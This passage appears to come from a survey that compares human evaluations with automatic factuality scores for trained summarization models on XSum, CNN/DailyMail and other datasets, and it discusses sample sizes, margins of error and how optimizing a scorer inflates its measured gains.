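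| SAMSum, BART | 6 | 16 | 8 | 5% |
| SAMSum, PEGASUS | 7 | 16 | 7 | 9% |
| XSum, BART | 1 | 15 | 14 | 0.05% |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6% |

All four comparisons favor the trained model, but only the result for BART on XSum is clear on its own. The paper reports a significant difference without naming its test. Thirty summaries can be enough when preferences are as one-sided as 15 to 1. The larger problem is that the raters saw the reference summaries. This matters most on XSum, because the clearest result comes from that dataset and most of its references contain unsupported details.

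Nan and colleagues did not use the reference in their human comparison. On XSum, raters preferred the CONSEQ summary as more factual in 18 of 100 cases and the original in 9. On CNN/DailyMail the split was 18 to 7. If raters had no real preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time for XSum and 4 percent for CNN/DailyMail. Most pairs were ties, so even if the gain is real, readers would notice a net improvement in only about one summary in ten. Raters also preferred the CONSEQ summaries for informativeness, by 22 to 9 on XSum and 42 to 22 on CNN/DailyMail.

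### Training on preferences

Chern and colleagues report some of the largest gains in human evaluations. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of summaries judged fully supported was 76 percent when the model was trained on ROUGE rankings and 99 percent when it was trained on rankings by either BARTScore or DAE. On XSum, it was 38 percent with ROUGE, 51 percent with BARTScore and 50 percent with DAE. With 200 summaries per system, the XSum gains over ROUGE are larger than chance would normally produce.

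However, a single expert made all the judgments, so agreement cannot be measured. The baseline is also unusual, because ranking by ROUGE can make a summarizer less faithful than standard training does. Wan and colleagues' raters found no errors in 98 percent of CNN/DailyMail summaries from a BART model with standard training. Their criteria were different, but it is quite possible that much of the rise from 76 to 99 percent only reverses a loss of faithfulness caused by the ROUGE rankings.

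The expert also rated relevance from 1 to 5. On CNN/DailyMail, relevance fell slightly, from 4.17 with ROUGE to 3.96 with BARTScore and 4.04 with DAE. On XSum, it rose from 3.25 with ROUGE to 3.50 with BARTScore and 3.29 with DAE.

Song and colleagues had people repeat the sentence-by-sentence evaluation of their summarizers on 70 documents, ten from each of seven datasets. The automatic evaluation covered 1,400 documents.

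| Llama-3-8B trained on feedback from | Sentences supported, people | Sentences supported, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| 8B judge, one grade | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 70B judge, one grade | 94.7% | 87.8% |
| 70B judge, three grades | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| 70B judge, sentences and key facts | 98.0% | 93.1% |

Human readers confirmed the main gain, finding that unsupported sentences fell from about one in ten to one in fifty. This 7.8-point difference is right at the margin of error if each document counts as one yes-or-no observation, a cautious assumption because most summaries contain several sentences. The decline with the weak judge could easily be due to chance in the human sample, but it agrees with the much larger automatic evaluation.

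The automatic evaluator was stricter than the raters here, but far more lenient in the XSum study. People also found that the best summarizer covered 69.7 percent of the key facts, up from 63.6 percent before training, so its gain in faithfulness did not come from leaving out important content.

### When a score chooses the test cases

Choi and colleagues compared their summarizer, trained to prefer beam search summaries over randomly sampled ones, with one trained on human preferences. They chose 100 Reddit posts for which only one of the two systems' summaries scored above 0.5 on AlignScore. Their own system had the higher-scoring summary for 50 of these posts.

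People agreed with AlignScore in 35 cases in the first group and 34 in the second, or 69 percent overall. This is useful evidence about the scorer, but agreement would probably be lower on pairs with closer scores.

The paper also reports that people preferred its system in 51 percent of cases overall. This figure is weak evidence of which system is better, because the researchers fixed the size of the two groups. If AlignScore favored their system in 80 percent of pairs in ordinary use, the same preferences would give a win rate of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 32, or about 62 percent. Finding the actual rate would require a random sample of posts.

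### A small test near the top of the scale

The 2026 method ConSUM combines agreement among samples with a check against the source. Its evaluation used 50 CNN/DailyMail articles and ratings from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |
| No selection | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Agreement and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| Agreement and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
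| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |

Readers rated summaries from one version of the method as slightly more factual than the ordinary summaries, and those from the other two as slightly less factual. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 across articles, the difference between two independent samples of 50 would have a margin of error of about 0.2, more than twice the best version's gain of 0.08. The scale also leaves little room above 4.79. The paper concludes that people preferred the new summaries, but these ratings don't establish that the new summaries are more faithful.

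### Scores and human judgments side by side

The arrows in this table run from the comparison system to the new one. For DAE error, lower is better.

| Study and dataset | Optimized score | Other scorer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues, XSum, weaker penalty | Entailment: 63.9 → 94.7% | Q²: 41.1 → 54.8 | Supported: 27.3 → 56.6% |
| Wan and colleagues, XSum, reranking | Composite: 8.1 → 20.2 | None held out | No error: 43.5 → 49.5% |
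| Wan and colleagues, XSum, lookahead | BS-Fact: 89.5 → 90.8 | DAE error: 63.5 → 50.0% | No error: 43.5 → 56.5% |
| Wan and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail, lookahead | BS-Fact: 94.2 → 95.3 | DAE error: 3.3 → 1.7% | No error: 98.0 → 98.5% |
| Gunasekara and colleagues, XSum, BART | Not reported | QuestEval precision: 35.4 → 39.3 (similar design) | Preferred 15 to 1 |
| Nan and colleagues, XSum | QUALS: −1.04 → −0.91 | FactCC: 23.6 → 22.4 | Preferred 18 to 9 |
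| Nan and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | QUALS: 0.02 → 0.09 | FactCC: 68.3 → 72.8 | Preferred 18 to 7 |
| Chern and colleagues, XSum, BARTScore | BARTScore: −2.42 → −1.87 | DAE: 32.8 → 37.5 | Supported: 38 → 51% |
| Chern and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail, BARTScore | BARTScore: −1.43 → −0.78 | DAE: 36.3 → 88.9 | Supported: 76 → 99% |
| Song and colleagues, seven datasets | Sentence checks: 86.4 → 93.1% | Same trend with GPT-4o | Supported: 90.2 → 98.0% |
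| ConSUM, CNN/DailyMail, with FENICE | Not reported | FIZZ: 68.4 → 65.9 (average of three summarizers) | Rating: 4.79 → 4.87 |

Human raters favored the new system in every row, although several of the differences could be due to chance. The size of a gain in score is a poor guide to how much readers will notice. On CNN/DailyMail, lookahead halved the DAE error rate, but raters had found errors in only 2 percent of the original summaries. Chern and colleagues' summarizer raised DAE by 53 points on the same dataset and the human figure by 23.

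A held-out scorer can also miss a gain. On XSum, FactCC scores fell after training with QUALS, though people tended to prefer the new summaries. Lookahead raised FactCC scores by only 0.4 points, but people found clearly fewer errors. FactCC is too unreliable on XSum to confirm or rule out an improvement.

The DAE results show most directly why it matters whether a scorer was also used to choose the summaries. On XSum, composite reranking, which used DAE to choose summaries, lowered the DAE error rate by 12.0 points, nearly as much as the 13.5 points for lookahead, which did not use DAE. But people found 6 points more error-free summaries with reranking and 13 points more with lookahead. This pattern is what we would expect if optimizing for a scorer inflates the gains it measures, but a sample of 200 is too small to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between the two methods.
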